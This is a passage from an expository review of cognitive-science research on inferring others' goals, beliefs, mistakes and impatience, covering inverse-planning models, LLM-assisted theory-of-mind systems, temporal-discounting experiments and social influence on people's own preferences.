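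The model that best matched the first group's choices, with a correlation of 0.94, tests one colour at a time, starting with nearby exits, and replaces it only when the player's moves make it improbable. This resembles Vul and colleagues' proposal that people answer after thinking of one or a few explanations.

The onlookers may not have tried very hard, since they earned 20 cents for about six minutes' work. Some may also have answered where the player was heading next, although the question asked which destination the player wanted after leaving the maze. *Less Egocentric Biases in Unsolicited Theory of Mind* (Pöppel, Marsella and Kopp, 2021) found that the bias was weaker for some kinds of decision.

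Assuming that others know what you know is often a sensible place to start. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, tested models on 687 paths that people had taken through mazes, scoring each model by how well it predicted the next move. When the players knew the maze and the exit, a model that assumed full knowledge predicted their moves much better than one that considered every combination of beliefs, but it did much worse when they had to search for the exit.

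The best model overall started with the assumption that the player knew everything and revisited it only when the moves became too surprising. It also took less than a tenth of the computing time of the model that considered everything. The onlookers in the exit experiment seem to have started with the same assumption but been slow to revisit it.

### The beliefs people choose to mention

People may also describe a belief because it explains an action well, rather than because they are surest that the person holds it. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people a player searching boxes for keys, often in the wrong place. After each scene, people ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one.

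Suppose the player walks to box 1. Even if the player almost certainly believes that box 2 is empty, that belief explains the walk less well than a belief that box 1 contains the blue key. Ying and colleagues measured this *causal relevance* by changing the belief in their model. A belief scores highly if the player would probably have acted the same way with it and differently without it.

People's rankings correlated at 0.81 with causal relevance but at only 0.36 with the probability that a statement was true. Combining that probability with how informative the statement would be to a listener raised the correlation to 0.68.

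The experiment probably understates how much truth matters, because the researchers chose only plausible statements. The instructions also asked people to think about which statements felt natural "when you see the player's actions", which may have encouraged them to explain the actions. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the written explanations of Alice's walk. Someone who wrote that Alice didn't know about the first doughnut shop may have chosen that belief because it best explained her route, without being very sure that she held it.

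In one scene, the player walked to box 3 although box 2 was closer. People gave a fairly high rank to the statement that the player thought the red key was in box 2 or box 3. The model ranked it low, because a good planner with that belief would have checked box 2 first. People apparently assumed the player might plan a little badly.

### Goals that survive a mistake

Baker and colleagues made 78 food-truck scenarios but left out five that didn't fit a rational agent. A model of mistakes would be most useful for those five. Baker and colleagues also suggest that people may assume too much rationality in others, which would explain why demonstrations of irrational choice are so surprising.

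Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested whether people allow for mistakes when they infer a goal. Their model's agent can go wrong in three ways:

- Goals: it may temporarily aim for something similar to its real goal, such as a misspelling of the word it wants to spell.
- Plans: it searches only part of the way ahead before acting, as in the earlier work by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.
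- Actions: it occasionally does something other than the next step in its plan.

They compared this full model with versions that each lacked one kind of mistake, and with a plain softmax agent, which works out the best plan completely but makes random errors in following it.

The first task used Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' maze, with its coloured gems and single-use keys. The researchers recruited 20 people and analysed the answers of 18. Each person watched 16 walks, some without mistakes and others in which the agent made a slip, backtracked or made a mistake it couldn't undo. Whenever the animation paused, they chose the gem or gems the agent most likely wanted, and they earned more for correct answers. Gems are simple goals that are hard to confuse, so the model for this task included only planning and action mistakes.

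In one walk, the agent uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it needs, then gets stuck at the second door. People named the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. The full model made the same inference. The softmax model lowered the probability of the red gem at that moment, because a perfect planner who wanted the red gem would not waste the key. It favoured the yellow gem, which was now the only one the agent could reach without a key.

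Over all 16 walks, the full model correlated with people's answers at 0.87. When the only mistakes were slips, the softmax model and the version without planning mistakes did slightly better than the full model. Both did much worse when the agent had planned badly. The version without slips did much better on bad plans than on slips.

In the second task, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, read from top to bottom. Alanqary and colleagues recruited 32 people and analysed data from 27, each of whom watched 10 of the 16 sequences. In one sequence, the agent wanted to spell "pear" but built "paer". People inferred the intended word despite the wrong order, and so did the full model.

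The softmax model favoured "reap" because an agent that never confuses its goal should be making the word closer to completion. The tower spelled "paer", which is "reap" upside down, so the agent could build "reap" by moving four blocks in turn. Correcting the tower to "pear" would take six moves.

The full model correlated with people's answers at 0.86 overall and did best on the misspellings. On planning and action mistakes, some simpler models did slightly better. Even a model with plain softmax noise matched people well when the agent had planned badly, probably because the agent corrected these mistakes within one or two moves, so they looked like slips. A detailed model of planning is useful when a bad plan has lasting effects, as with the wasted key.

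These correlations somewhat overstate how well the models fit people's answers. Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's parameters to maximise its correlation with those answers, then reported that same correlation. Unlike the food-truck study, they didn't test the models on separate data. In the word task, they also tried 48 settings of the full model but only six of the softmax model. However, the full model beat its rivals at most of its other settings too, so the larger number of settings probably doesn't explain why it came first overall.

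Correlation also ignores confidence. A model that assigned the right gem a probability of 40% whenever people assigned it 80%, and scaled its other answers to match, could still correlate perfectly with people's answers. In the maze, the softmax model fitted best with the noisiest setting the researchers tried, much as the fixed-goal model in the 2009 maze study needed extra noise to explain a change of mind.

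### Noticing a mistake without being able to name it

After each of the last two sequences, participants also had to judge whether the agent had made a mistake. Nobody reported a mistake that hadn't happened. When the agent had made one, 81% of participants noticed it in the maze and 70% in the word task. But in the word task they correctly identified action mistakes only 20% of the time, and some couldn't remember the sequence well enough to describe what had gone wrong.

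Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people don't need to consciously recognise an agent's mistake to infer its goal. On this view, people implicitly treat a dropped block as a mistake and give it less weight when judging the goal, even if they can't report that the agent dropped it by accident.

But people could also infer the right goal without attributing a mistake. Someone who chooses the word that looks most like the tower will choose "pear" for "paer". Goal judgements alone can't show whether people are attributing a mistake or only picking the closest match. If they do allow for a slip, they should treat a misplaced block differently when the agent obviously fumbled it than when the agent placed it carefully.

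The 20% figure is also based on few answers, since 27 people answering twice gives at most 54. If about a quarter of those were about action mistakes, 20% is roughly three correct answers out of 13 or 14. Asking people immediately after every sequence would provide more data and rely less on memory.

The difference between inferring a goal and naming a mistake also matters for temptation. People who don't mention temptation when they explain someone's walk may still allow for it when they predict the next one, so a researcher should ask for both explanations and predictions.

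### Letting a language model write the agent

The researchers in these studies wrote a separate model for each task by hand. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, gave most of this work to a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their system, LIRAS, receives the instructions and pictures that participants saw, with some added details such as the size of the grid. The language model writes code for the rules of the world, what the agent might want or believe, and what the agent can see. It also lists the objects in each picture, square by square. A standard inverse-planning program then calculates the answers.

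The tests reused average ratings from the food-truck study and from a study of an astronaut who crosses different terrains to collect packages. The researchers also recruited 100 new people for five versions of the keys-and-gems maze, 20 for each version, and excluded 13 who rated every option as likely. For comparison, they put the same questions directly to Gemini and to OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers. The correlations with people's ratings were:

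| Judgement | LIRAS | o3 | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Gems: one key per door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
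| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Gems: two players cooperate | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

LIRAS matched the food-truck belief ratings about as well as the handwritten model, but it scored lower on desires (0.75 against 0.91). The comparison isn't quite fair, because LIRAS was tested on all 78 walks, including the five that Baker and colleagues had left out.

LIRAS needed its inverse-planning step. When Gemini wrote the same code but had to estimate the answers itself, its correlations on the food trucks fell to 0.03 for beliefs and 0.19 for desires. But o3, which had no such step, did slightly better than LIRAS on three of the nine judgements. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so we can't tell from these results whether a current one would benefit from a separate inverse planner.

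LIRAS is good at taking account of a rule given in a single sentence of the instructions, such as whether keys are reusable. In one maze, the agent walks past some nearby blue keys towards another one. If each key works only once, this suggests the agent wants gem B. If keys are reusable, the same key also opens the way to gem A, and both people and LIRAS rated the two gems about equally likely. The language models on their own still chose only B.

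Ying and colleagues say these results are close to the best any model could achieve, because the average ratings from one half of the participants correlated with those from the other half at only 0.73 to 0.80. This underestimates the limit, so there is still room for improvement. The average of 20 people is less noisy than the average of ten. If the two halves correlate at 0.78, the standard formula for combining halves implies that a perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.94 with the full group's average.

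More importantly for bounded agents, every agent that LIRAS writes is nearly rational. It may have false beliefs and make random slips, but it doesn't forget, cut its search short or give in to temptation. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) drops the assumption that agents plan. A language model writes candidate programs for an agent's habits and routines, and Bayesian inference uses the agent's actions to weight them.

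Besides comparing such systems with human ratings, researchers can compare them with what an ideal Bayesian observer would conclude. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) did this in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. In their version of the food-truck task, an agent heads for a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes to a Chinese one instead of a Mexican one. GPT-4o proposed 20 possible preferences and estimated how probable each would make the agent's moves. Applying Bayes' rule to these estimates gave the ranking Japanese, Chinese, Mexican a probability of 48%. When GPT-4o judged the preferences directly, it gave that ranking 1%.

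Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, tested their system on questions with known answers. The system uses a language model to select which mental states to include. It adds a new one, such as a belief, only if the gain in certainty about the final answer justifies the extra complexity.

That rule could lead to a badly wrong conclusion about the smoker. Adding temptation makes the model more complex and its answer less certain, so someone following the rule would leave temptation out and remain confident that the smoker prefers to smoke.

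## How people estimate another person's impatience

People who watch someone walk to lunch can sometimes infer that the person is impatient, but they learn little about how impatient. Choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later are more informative, because each choice puts a limit on the person's discount rate. In several experiments, participants predicted another person's choices of this kind, saw the actual choice after each prediction, and gradually learned how that person weighed delay. Unknown to the participants, the other person was a computer program, so the researchers knew how it weighed delay.

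### Forty guesses about a stranger

In *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, Devaine and Daunizeau (2017) recruited 56 people for a three-phase experiment. Participants first made 40 choices for themselves, each between a smaller payment (€2 to €12) in three days and a larger one (up to €35) after a delay of up to a year. They then predicted 40 choices by someone they believed was an earlier participant, and earned more for correct predictions. Finally, they faced the original 40 choices again, in the same order.

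Each phase also included 40 choices about effort and 40 about risk. For effort, participants could squeeze a grip at 10% of their maximum force for a small payment, or at up to 90% for a larger one. For risk, they could take a 90% chance of a small payment or a lower chance of a larger one.

The program that played the other person came in three versions:

- Same: it had the participant's own attitude to the cost, as measured in the first phase, and made no mistakes.
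- Different: it was more impatient than the participant if the participant was more patient than the median person in a pilot study, and less impatient otherwise. It also made no mistakes.
- Noisy: it had the participant's own attitude but made random mistakes.

Each participant saw all three versions, one for each cost, so only about a third of participants had a Different partner for delay. The researchers also chose the options so that the partner took the low-cost one exactly half the time, which meant participants could learn nothing useful just from how often the partner waited.

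### Why one surprising choice proves little

Devaine and Daunizeau model the participant as a Bayesian observer who assumes that the other person discounts hyperbolically, with constant k, and chooses by softmax, with noise parameter α. The observer starts with bell-shaped priors for log k and log α and updates both after each of the other person's choices.

With two unknowns, a surprising choice has two explanations. Suppose an observer thinks a k of 0.01 or 0.1 per day is likely, with a probability of 0.45 each, and gives a very impatient k of 1 only 0.1. The observer also thinks the person is equally likely to be reliable (α = 1 per euro) or erratic (α = 0.1). The person then takes €10 now over €20 in five days, and does the same the next two times:

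| Probability that the person is | At first | After one choice | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very impatient | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Erratic | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

From the first choice, the observer mainly concludes that the person is erratic. An observer who already knew that the person was reliable would have assigned a probability of 0.87 to the person being very impatient after that choice.

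In this case the observer soon revises their estimate, because their prior gave a k of 1 a reasonable probability. A bell-shaped prior gives extreme values much less probability. Devaine and Daunizeau simulated observers who saw 40 choices, and found that their estimates of the other person's attitude followed the true value closely near the middle of the prior. Towards the extremes, the estimates levelled off and the observers attributed more of the behaviour to noise. They therefore judged a very impatient person to be fairly impatient and rather careless, and a very patient person to be less patient than they were.

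A wider prior reduces this error but makes the estimate depend more on which choices the observer happens to see. With only 40 choices, some bias towards the expected value can improve predictions overall. But these results come from simulated observers. The experiment compared matched and mismatched partners, so it doesn't show whether human estimates level off in the same way.

### Starting from oneself

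Participants predicted the Same partner better than the Different one in their first five guesses, but Devaine and Daunizeau detected no difference in the last five. This change was statistically significant (F = 13.5, p = 0.0002). Participants seem to have first assumed that the other person was like them, and then to have corrected that assumption as they received feedback.

The results for the Noisy partner support this explanation. At first, participants also predicted this partner better than the Different one, although it made random mistakes. By the end they predicted it worse, because its mistakes remained unpredictable.

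The design makes it less likely that participants instead began by imagining an average person. The Different partner always differed from the participant in the direction of the pilot median, so someone who expected an average stranger should have found this partner fairly easy to predict, unless the partner was far beyond the median.

The test pools delay, effort and risk, so it doesn't establish the effect for impatience alone. For that, Devaine and Daunizeau fitted the Bayesian observer to each person's predictions and estimated what the person had believed about the partner before any feedback. They then compared this starting guess with the person's own attitude. They also compared the later change in the person's own attitude with the distance between that attitude and the person's final estimate of the partner:

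| Cost | Variation in starting guesses explained by own attitude | Variation in attitude change explained by distance from the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 36.0% | 10.1% |
| Effort | 29.2% | 6.0% |
| Risk | 37.8% | 26.9% |

For delay, the first figure means a correlation of 0.6 between people's own impatience and the impatience they first expected in a stranger. This may be somewhat too high. About two thirds of participants had a partner with exactly their own discount rate, and the fit used all 40 predictions. If the fit attributed some of what participants had learned to their starting guess, that guess would look more like their own rate than it was. The pooled comparison of early and late guesses doesn't have this problem, because it only counts correct answers.

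### When oneself is a good guide

*False-consensus bias* is the tendency to expect others to resemble oneself more than they do. If people's guesses about a stranger's attitude correlate with their own attitudes, that doesn't prove they have this bias, because expecting some resemblance may be sensible.

Devaine and Daunizeau argue that it is. Suppose each environment has a best discount rate, which depends, for example, on how often promised rewards fail to arrive. Nobody knows this rate, but everyone has an inborn leaning and learns a little from experience. A person's own discount rate is then their best estimate of the right one. Since strangers have been estimating the same thing, the person should expect their rates to be similar. In this model, the best first guess about a stranger is

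w × (own rate) + (1 − w) × (average inborn leaning)

The weight w is close to 1 if people's discount rates come mostly from experience and close to 0 if those rates are mostly inborn. For example, if inborn leanings are less precise than the lessons of experience, with three times the variance, w is three quarters.

Another, simpler argument doesn't need a best rate. Someone who knows nothing about how impatient people usually are has only themselves as an example. How good an example they are depends on how much people vary. Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016), in *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, measured the discount rate, k, of 738 people aged 14 to 24. The natural logarithm of k had a standard deviation of 1.82, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about six in k.

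Suppose a member of this group has to guess the k of another member chosen at random. If they guess the group's average, their typical error (the root mean square) is 1.82 log units. If they guess their own k, it is 1.82 × √2 = 2.57 log units, or a factor of about 13, because both people differ from the average. Their own k is still a better guess than any fixed value that misses the average by more than a factor of six. So it is reasonable for people to start from their own rate when they have very little idea of what is typical, and to give it less weight when they know more.

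Devaine and Daunizeau accept that the best starting point for estimating someone's attitude would be the actual distribution of attitudes in the population. They suggest that people who start from their own attitude get closer to this distribution anyway, because their attitude moves towards those of the people they meet. But the experiment can't show whether starting from one's own attitude helps in ordinary life, because the researchers chose how similar the partners were. Two of each participant's three partners shared the participant's attitude, so assuming similarity was usually right.

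*Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* (Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) used real people's choices, though about snacks rather than delay. Thirty-one participants learned which snack a partner had chosen from each of 20 pairs, seeing each pair 30 times with feedback that was correct 80% of the time. Partners shared the participant's preference in 361 of 583 cases (62%) and chose the generally more popular snack 63% of the time, so participants' own taste predicted a partner's choice almost as well as knowing what most people like.

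In simulations based on these preferences, learners who started from their own taste did 7.2 percentage points better on the first guess than those who started neutral. The advantage almost disappeared once both had enough feedback. When Tarantola and colleagues gave the simulated partners random preferences instead, relying on one's own taste made predictions worse.

The real participants didn't fully correct their starting assumption. Even in the last ten rounds, when they had stopped improving, they made more mistakes when a partner's choice differed from their own. In the best-fitting model, participants' tastes affected what they believed at first and, separately, biased each answer slightly towards the snack they liked.

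The influence of people's own tastes may have little to do with how they think about others. A second group of 30 did the same task without being told that the answers were anyone's choices, and their own tastes influenced them in a similar way. The first group took better account of which snacks are popular, which helped them on the first guess.

A study of impatience would give weaker support than the snack results for using your own preferences as a starting point when estimating someone else's. Two strangers often agree about snacks because most people prefer a Twix to Polo Fruits. But if you already know a population's average impatience, learning that one member is unusually impatient doesn't help you estimate the impatience of another member chosen at random.

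### How much people learn

At the end of the prediction phase, participants in Devaine and Daunizeau's experiment correctly predicted about 90% of their partner's choices about delay, or 93% excluding the Noisy partner. Always guessing the same answer would have scored 50% over the whole phase. The payments and delays also varied between questions, so participants must have learned roughly how their partner traded money against time. Devaine and Daunizeau tested a model in which people learn only how often the partner chooses the shorter delay, and it fitted participants' predictions less well than the Bayesian model.

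Such high scores make it hard to tell how precise people's estimates were. Participants whose fitted estimates were closer to the truth made better predictions at the end for effort and risk, but not for delay, probably because nearly everyone was doing well on delay. Correct predictions also don't show that participants thought of the partner as impatient, since they would have made the same predictions about a partner who doubted that later payments would arrive.

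Accuracy was slightly lower in other experiments. In *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence*, Su, Garvert and colleagues (2024) had 76 people aged 18 to 36 and 78 aged 60 to 80 learn about two partners. The impatient partner's discount rate (k) was ten times the participant's own, and the patient partner's was a tenth of it. The younger group correctly predicted 83% of the impatient partner's choices and 86% of the patient partner's, and the older group predicted 82% and 85%.

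Su and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, which makes them look better than they are. The options were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from k = 0.0001 to k = 1. For a participant in the middle of that range, the patient partner would take the later payment about 75% of the time, so someone who always guessed "later" would be right that often. Always guessing "sooner" would work equally well for the impatient partner. The three-point difference between the partners was statistically significant, but it might also come from the options. If most participants were more patient than the middle of the range, the patient partner's choices would have been more uniform and so easier to guess.

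After enough feedback, people's estimates may depend little on their starting assumption. In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability* (Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2015), participants' final estimates of a partner's discount rate showed no significant bias towards their own. The analysis included only 22 people, so it could have missed a small bias.

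Learning about one person can change people's estimate of another person's impatience. In a second experiment, Garvert and colleagues taught participants one partner's discount rate and later introduced another partner, whose rate was on the opposite side of the participant's own. As participants learned about the new partner, their estimate of the first partner's rate moved towards the new partner's. An ideal observer could make the same adjustment, since each new person is evidence about people in general. But participants had already received feedback on many of the first partner's choices, so this evidence should have had little effect, and they may instead have been mixing up the two partners.

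### The observer's own impatience changes

Garvert and colleagues mainly wanted to know how learning about another person affects the learner. In their first experiment, 27 people made 100 choices between a smaller payment that day and a larger one later. They then chose on behalf of a partner, with feedback, until they had either got 85% right over 20 choices or made 60 choices in total. In a final block of 200 choices, they alternated between choosing for themselves and for the partner.

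Participants' own discount rates moved towards their partner's. Garvert and colleagues measured each person's shift as a share of the original distance between the two rates, and the average was reliably above zero (t = 3.06, p = 0.006). The average shift was about 0.65 times the standard deviation of the shifts across the 22 people analysed, so people varied a lot, and some probably moved away from the partner or not at all.

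Simply repeating the partner's choices doesn't seem to explain the shift. In a control task, participants saw each choice as a dot on a graph and learned which side of an invisible line it was on. They gave the same kinds of answers without having to imagine anyone's preferences, and their own discount rates didn't change detectably. But people did shift towards a partner they knew was a computer, so they probably weren't trying to fit in.

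Moutoussis and colleagues explain the shift by proposing that people are unsure of their own tastes. On this view, someone choosing between £10 now and £15 next month has only a rough belief about how much they mind waiting, and other people's choices give them evidence about their own preferences. Devaine and Daunizeau make a slightly different argument, that other people's choices are evidence about the best way to discount.

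In the model, the logarithm of a person's discount rate is uncertain, with standard deviation u. The person thinks that they and the partner belong to the same group, whose members vary with standard deviation σ. After learning the partner's rate, they should move towards it by this share of the distance:

u² / (u² + 2σ² + v²)

Here v is the remaining uncertainty about the partner, and σ² appears twice because both people can differ from the group's average. People should move further when they are less sure of their own taste, and less when they think the partner's group is varied.

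Suppose u is 1.2, σ is 1.13 and v is close to zero, which are plausible values given the averages that Moutoussis and colleagues fitted. The share is then 0.36, so a person with a k of 0.01 who learns about someone with a k of 0.1 should end up with a k of about 0.023. This illustrates the formula and is not a measured average.

In one experiment, 738 participants first made 60 choices for themselves. They then predicted the choices of a partner with a common name, whose discount rate was about ten times or one tenth their own, and finally chose for themselves again. The vast majority of participants' discount rates moved towards their partner's without passing it, as the model predicts. Participants also became slightly more patient overall, which the researchers couldn't fully explain.

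The evidence that uncertainty causes the shift is weaker. Moutoussis and colleagues report that the shift was larger in people with a higher u (partial correlation 0.61) and smaller in people with a higher σ (−0.56). But they estimated both numbers from all of each person's choices, including those made after the shift, so a large shift would itself tend to produce a high estimate of u or a low estimate of σ. A stricter test would estimate u from the first 60 choices and use it to predict the shift.

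Participants' first choices offer some support for the idea that people are unsure of their own tastes. Moutoussis and colleagues compared a softmax model, in which people have a fixed discount rate and make random errors, with one in which people draw a slightly different rate for each choice. The second model fitted 64% of participants better, though the average margin was small. It also removed a puzzling pattern in the softmax results, where impatient people seemed to make more errors. However, the same equation would fit someone who has a fixed taste but compares the payments imprecisely, so the better fit doesn't prove that people are unsure what they like.

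*Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence* (Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2021) tested young people again after about a year and a half. They were less uncertain about their own preferences and shifted less towards the partner than before. At the first test, age correlated only weakly with the size of the shift (−0.10).

A study of brain injuries fits the theory less well. Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, gave the two-partner task to 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 17 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 71 with none. Those with damage elsewhere were the least certain of their own discount rates. If uncertainty were the main cause of influence, they should have been influenced the most, but they were less susceptible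 overall than those with medial prefrontal damage. Because that group had only 17 people, the result is a reason for caution about the theory but does not refute it.

People who learn about others equally accurately can still differ in how much others influence them. The older adults in the 2024 study learned about as accurately as the younger ones and began with similar discount rates, but the impatient partner influenced them more.

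Devaine and Daunizeau also found a shift, though their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence about starting guesses. Participants who strongly disliked a cost at the start became more tolerant of it whether their partner was Same or Different, so much of that change may be regression to the mean. But participants answered identical questions before and after, and some may have repeated remembered answers, which would hide a real shift. Only 19% of participants noticed any change in themselves.

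If researchers measure participants' own discount rates only after asking about someone else's, a resemblance between the two could mean that participants projected their own impatience onto the other person or that they adopted the other person's. Measuring participants' own rates first avoids this ambiguity. Merely seeing other people's choices may also influence participants' own. In *Impulsive Social Influence Increases Impulsive Choices on a Temporal Discounting Task*, Gilman, Curran and colleagues (2014) found that 51 young adults took the sooner payment more often after seeing peers make impulsive choices than after seeing them make patient ones.

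### Impatience or a lapse?

All these tasks measure a trait from one-off choices between two payments. The participant never sees what the partner does as the payments draw near. A Naive and a Sophisticated agent with the same k would make the same choices, because neither has a later decision to foresee. Someone could predict 90% of a partner's choices without having any opinion about whether the partner sticks to plans. Participants are also not asked whether taking the money early is a mistake or simply what the partner wants.

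The closest evidence comes from Fedyk (2025), *Asymmetric Naïveté*, which compared how much of a tedious online task participants chose to do right away with how much they chose to do later. Their choices gave an estimated β of 0.82, where 1 would mean no present bias. Participants expected other people to put off work, with predictions implying a β of 0.87, but did not expect to do so themselves (β of 1.03).

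In a 2016 working version of the paper, Fedyk also describes a survey of 57 accounting students who had to email their instructor the name of a company they wanted to analyse. On average, the students predicted that they would send it 22 days before the deadline and that their classmates would send it 9 days before. The class actually sent it 7 days before. Students may also have emailed late because they were busy, so the survey is weaker evidence about present bias than the experiment, which compared choices made at different times about the same work.

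Participants who saw no present bias in themselves still expected nearly the right amount in strangers, which complicates the idea that people use themselves as a model for others. People may know fairly well how much they dislike waiting but overestimate their own self-control, which would reconcile this result with the discount-rate experiments. They may judge other people's self-control from watching them miss deadlines.

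People can expect someone to change their mind without seeing the change as a lapse. *Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self* comes closer to showing that people see such changes as lapses. In its five experiments, people were more willing to choose a harsh penalty for failing at a goal when the contract was for someone else, and they thought the penalty would work better on others than on themselves. Choosing such a contract for someone makes most sense if you think their plan deserves protection from their later choices.

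But people may not treat self-control as a sign of what someone really prefers. Sela, Berger and Kim (2017), in *How Self-Control Shapes the Meaning of Choice*, propose that people see their own choices as less indicative of their preferences when they make those choices through self-control. If people judge others in the same way, they could recognise that Beth took the long way to the café to avoid temptation and still conclude that she really prefers a doughnut. Under the lunch model, the same detour implies that she doesn't.

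A direct test would show participants a preference reversal. On day 0, someone chooses €30 in 40 days over €20 in 30 days, but on day 30 they take the €20 instead of waiting for the €30. Participants would say which payment the person prefers overall, whether the person will regret switching, and what the person will plan next time. Some participants would also learn that an unexpected bill arrived on day 29, since a good reason to switch ought to make the choice look less like a lapse in self-control.

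The researchers could then ask participants to act on their judgement. In *What Motivates Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), some people decide which combinations of sooner and later payments others may choose from. Similarly, participants who had seen the reversal could decide whether to remove the €20 option from the person's next choice. If they removed it more often for someone who had abandoned a plan than for someone who had wanted the €20 all along, they would be treating the reversal as a lapse and not just as impatience.

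## What agreement and disagreement with people show

Suppose a model infers from three lunches that the walker prefers the café, and a group of onlookers who saw the same lunches agrees. Their agreement might mean that the onlookers reached that conclusion in the same way as the model, that the walker really does prefer the café, or that the café is better for her, so a helper should steer her towards it.

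One of these claims can be true while another is false. Onlookers who only add up the steps of each walk would also choose the café, so that answer alone doesn't show that they reason as the model does. Onlookers who do reason as the model does could still be wrong about this walker. An observer who knows precisely how much someone enjoys doughnuts would still have to decide whether the enjoyment at the shop's door should outweigh the plan made at home. A high correlation between a model's answers and people's answers is a starting point for all three claims, but each needs further evidence.

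### Matching answers and matching reasoning

To show that people reason as a model does, researchers have to rule out other ways of reaching the same answers. Jern and colleagues did this for their ranking of 47 choices. About half of their 85 students ranked choices between bags of candy by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for item X. The others ranked choices between sets of electric shocks by how strongly each suggested a tolerance for shock X. The researchers dropped five outliers and compared the average rankings with those of an inverse-planning model with no fitted parameters. The rank correlation was 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks.

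They then tested each half of the model separately. Bayes' rule compares how probable a choice would be for someone who loves X with how probable it would be for people in general. A model that used only the probability for X-lovers had a correlation of −0.51 with people's candy rankings. It treats taking X over A and B as weaker evidence than taking X over A alone, because an extra option makes any one choice less probable. A model that used only how improbable the choice was for people in general did better, at 0.74. But it can treat a choice between two bags that both contain X as equally strong evidence as a choice of X over A, even though the first choice reveals nothing about whether the person likes X.

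Jern and colleagues also built a feature-based model that leaves out utility and adds up ten visible features, such as the number of items taken and the number passed up. On choices left out of the fitting, its average correlation was 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for inverse planning. A fitting method that guards better against overfitting raised the feature-based model's correlations to 0.85 and 0.88, which leaves inverse planning with a clear advantage for candies but almost none for shocks.

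Averages can also hide how individuals reason. Suppose half the students rank the shocks only by how many the chooser accepted, and the other half only by how many the chooser avoided. The average ranking will look as if students weighed both, although none did. Something like this may have happened in the shock group. For 21 of its 39 students, a single feature matched the student's ranking better than the inverse-planning model did, and the best feature differed from student to student. The features had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers fitted their weights to each student. But they also had that advantage in the candy group, where most students' rankings needed at least four features to match the model.

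A better test is a case where simple rules conflict. Lee takes a bag with X and A, leaving two other bags of two candies each. Rachel takes a bag with only X, leaving two bags of one candy each. One old rule in psychology is that a choice is more revealing when the chosen option contains fewer things, which suggests that Rachel likes X more. Another is that a choice is more revealing when the chooser gives up more things, which suggests that Lee does. The rules don't specify which should take priority. The inverse-planning model favours Rachel, and the 20 people Jern and colleagues asked also favoured her on average.

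The experiments support the general idea that people work back from choices to preferences, but they don't show which choice rule people have in mind. When the researchers replaced softmax with two other rules, the correlation for candies stayed between 0.96 and 0.98.

Similar choices can mislead, because a language model may choose as people do without weighing quality and price as people are thought to. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 language models to choose between standard and premium products, framing the purchase as either a treat or a routine replacement. All 12 chose the premium product more often when it was a treat, as people do. According to the theory being tested, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure this, only 26% of the combinations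 of model and prompt type showed both changes, which is about what one would expect if each change were equally likely to go either way. The study compared the models with a theory of human choice and earlier human evidence, and did not ask people the same questions, so the comparison is only as good as the theory.

### Checking answers against known preferences

The choosers in Jern and colleagues' study were imaginary, so the students' rankings couldn't be right or wrong about any real person. The same is true of people's judgments about the walks to lunch. Agreement between the model and the onlookers in such studies can make a conclusion about a real person more credible only if the two tend to make different mistakes.

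Suppose a model and people each answer 80% of two-choice questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and 94% of those shared answers are correct. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question, but only 80% of the shared answers are correct. Adjusting a model until it matches people moves it towards making the same mistakes as people.

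To measure how accurately people infer preferences, researchers need to know the choosers' preferences. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) recorded 16 people repeatedly choosing between two ways of dividing points between themselves and someone else. The researchers worked out each person's ideal division from these choices. Another 46 people then watched 12 decisions by each chooser and estimated that chooser's ideal division. Depending on the condition, they saw which division the chooser picked, how long the decision took, both or neither.

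Decision time is informative because people hesitate when two options are about equally good. In this study, an option's value falls with the square of its distance from the chooser's ideal. Someone whose ideal is to keep 70% of the points hesitates between keeping 50% and 90%, but chooses quickly between keeping 70% and 100%. An observer who sees a long pause over the first pair can guess that the ideal is near 70%, even without seeing the choice.

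The observers' final estimates had these correlations with the choosers' measured preferences:

| What the observer saw | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Neither choices nor times | 0.13 (not statistically significant) |
| Times only | 0.41 |
| Choices only | 0.84 |
| Choices and times | 0.84 |

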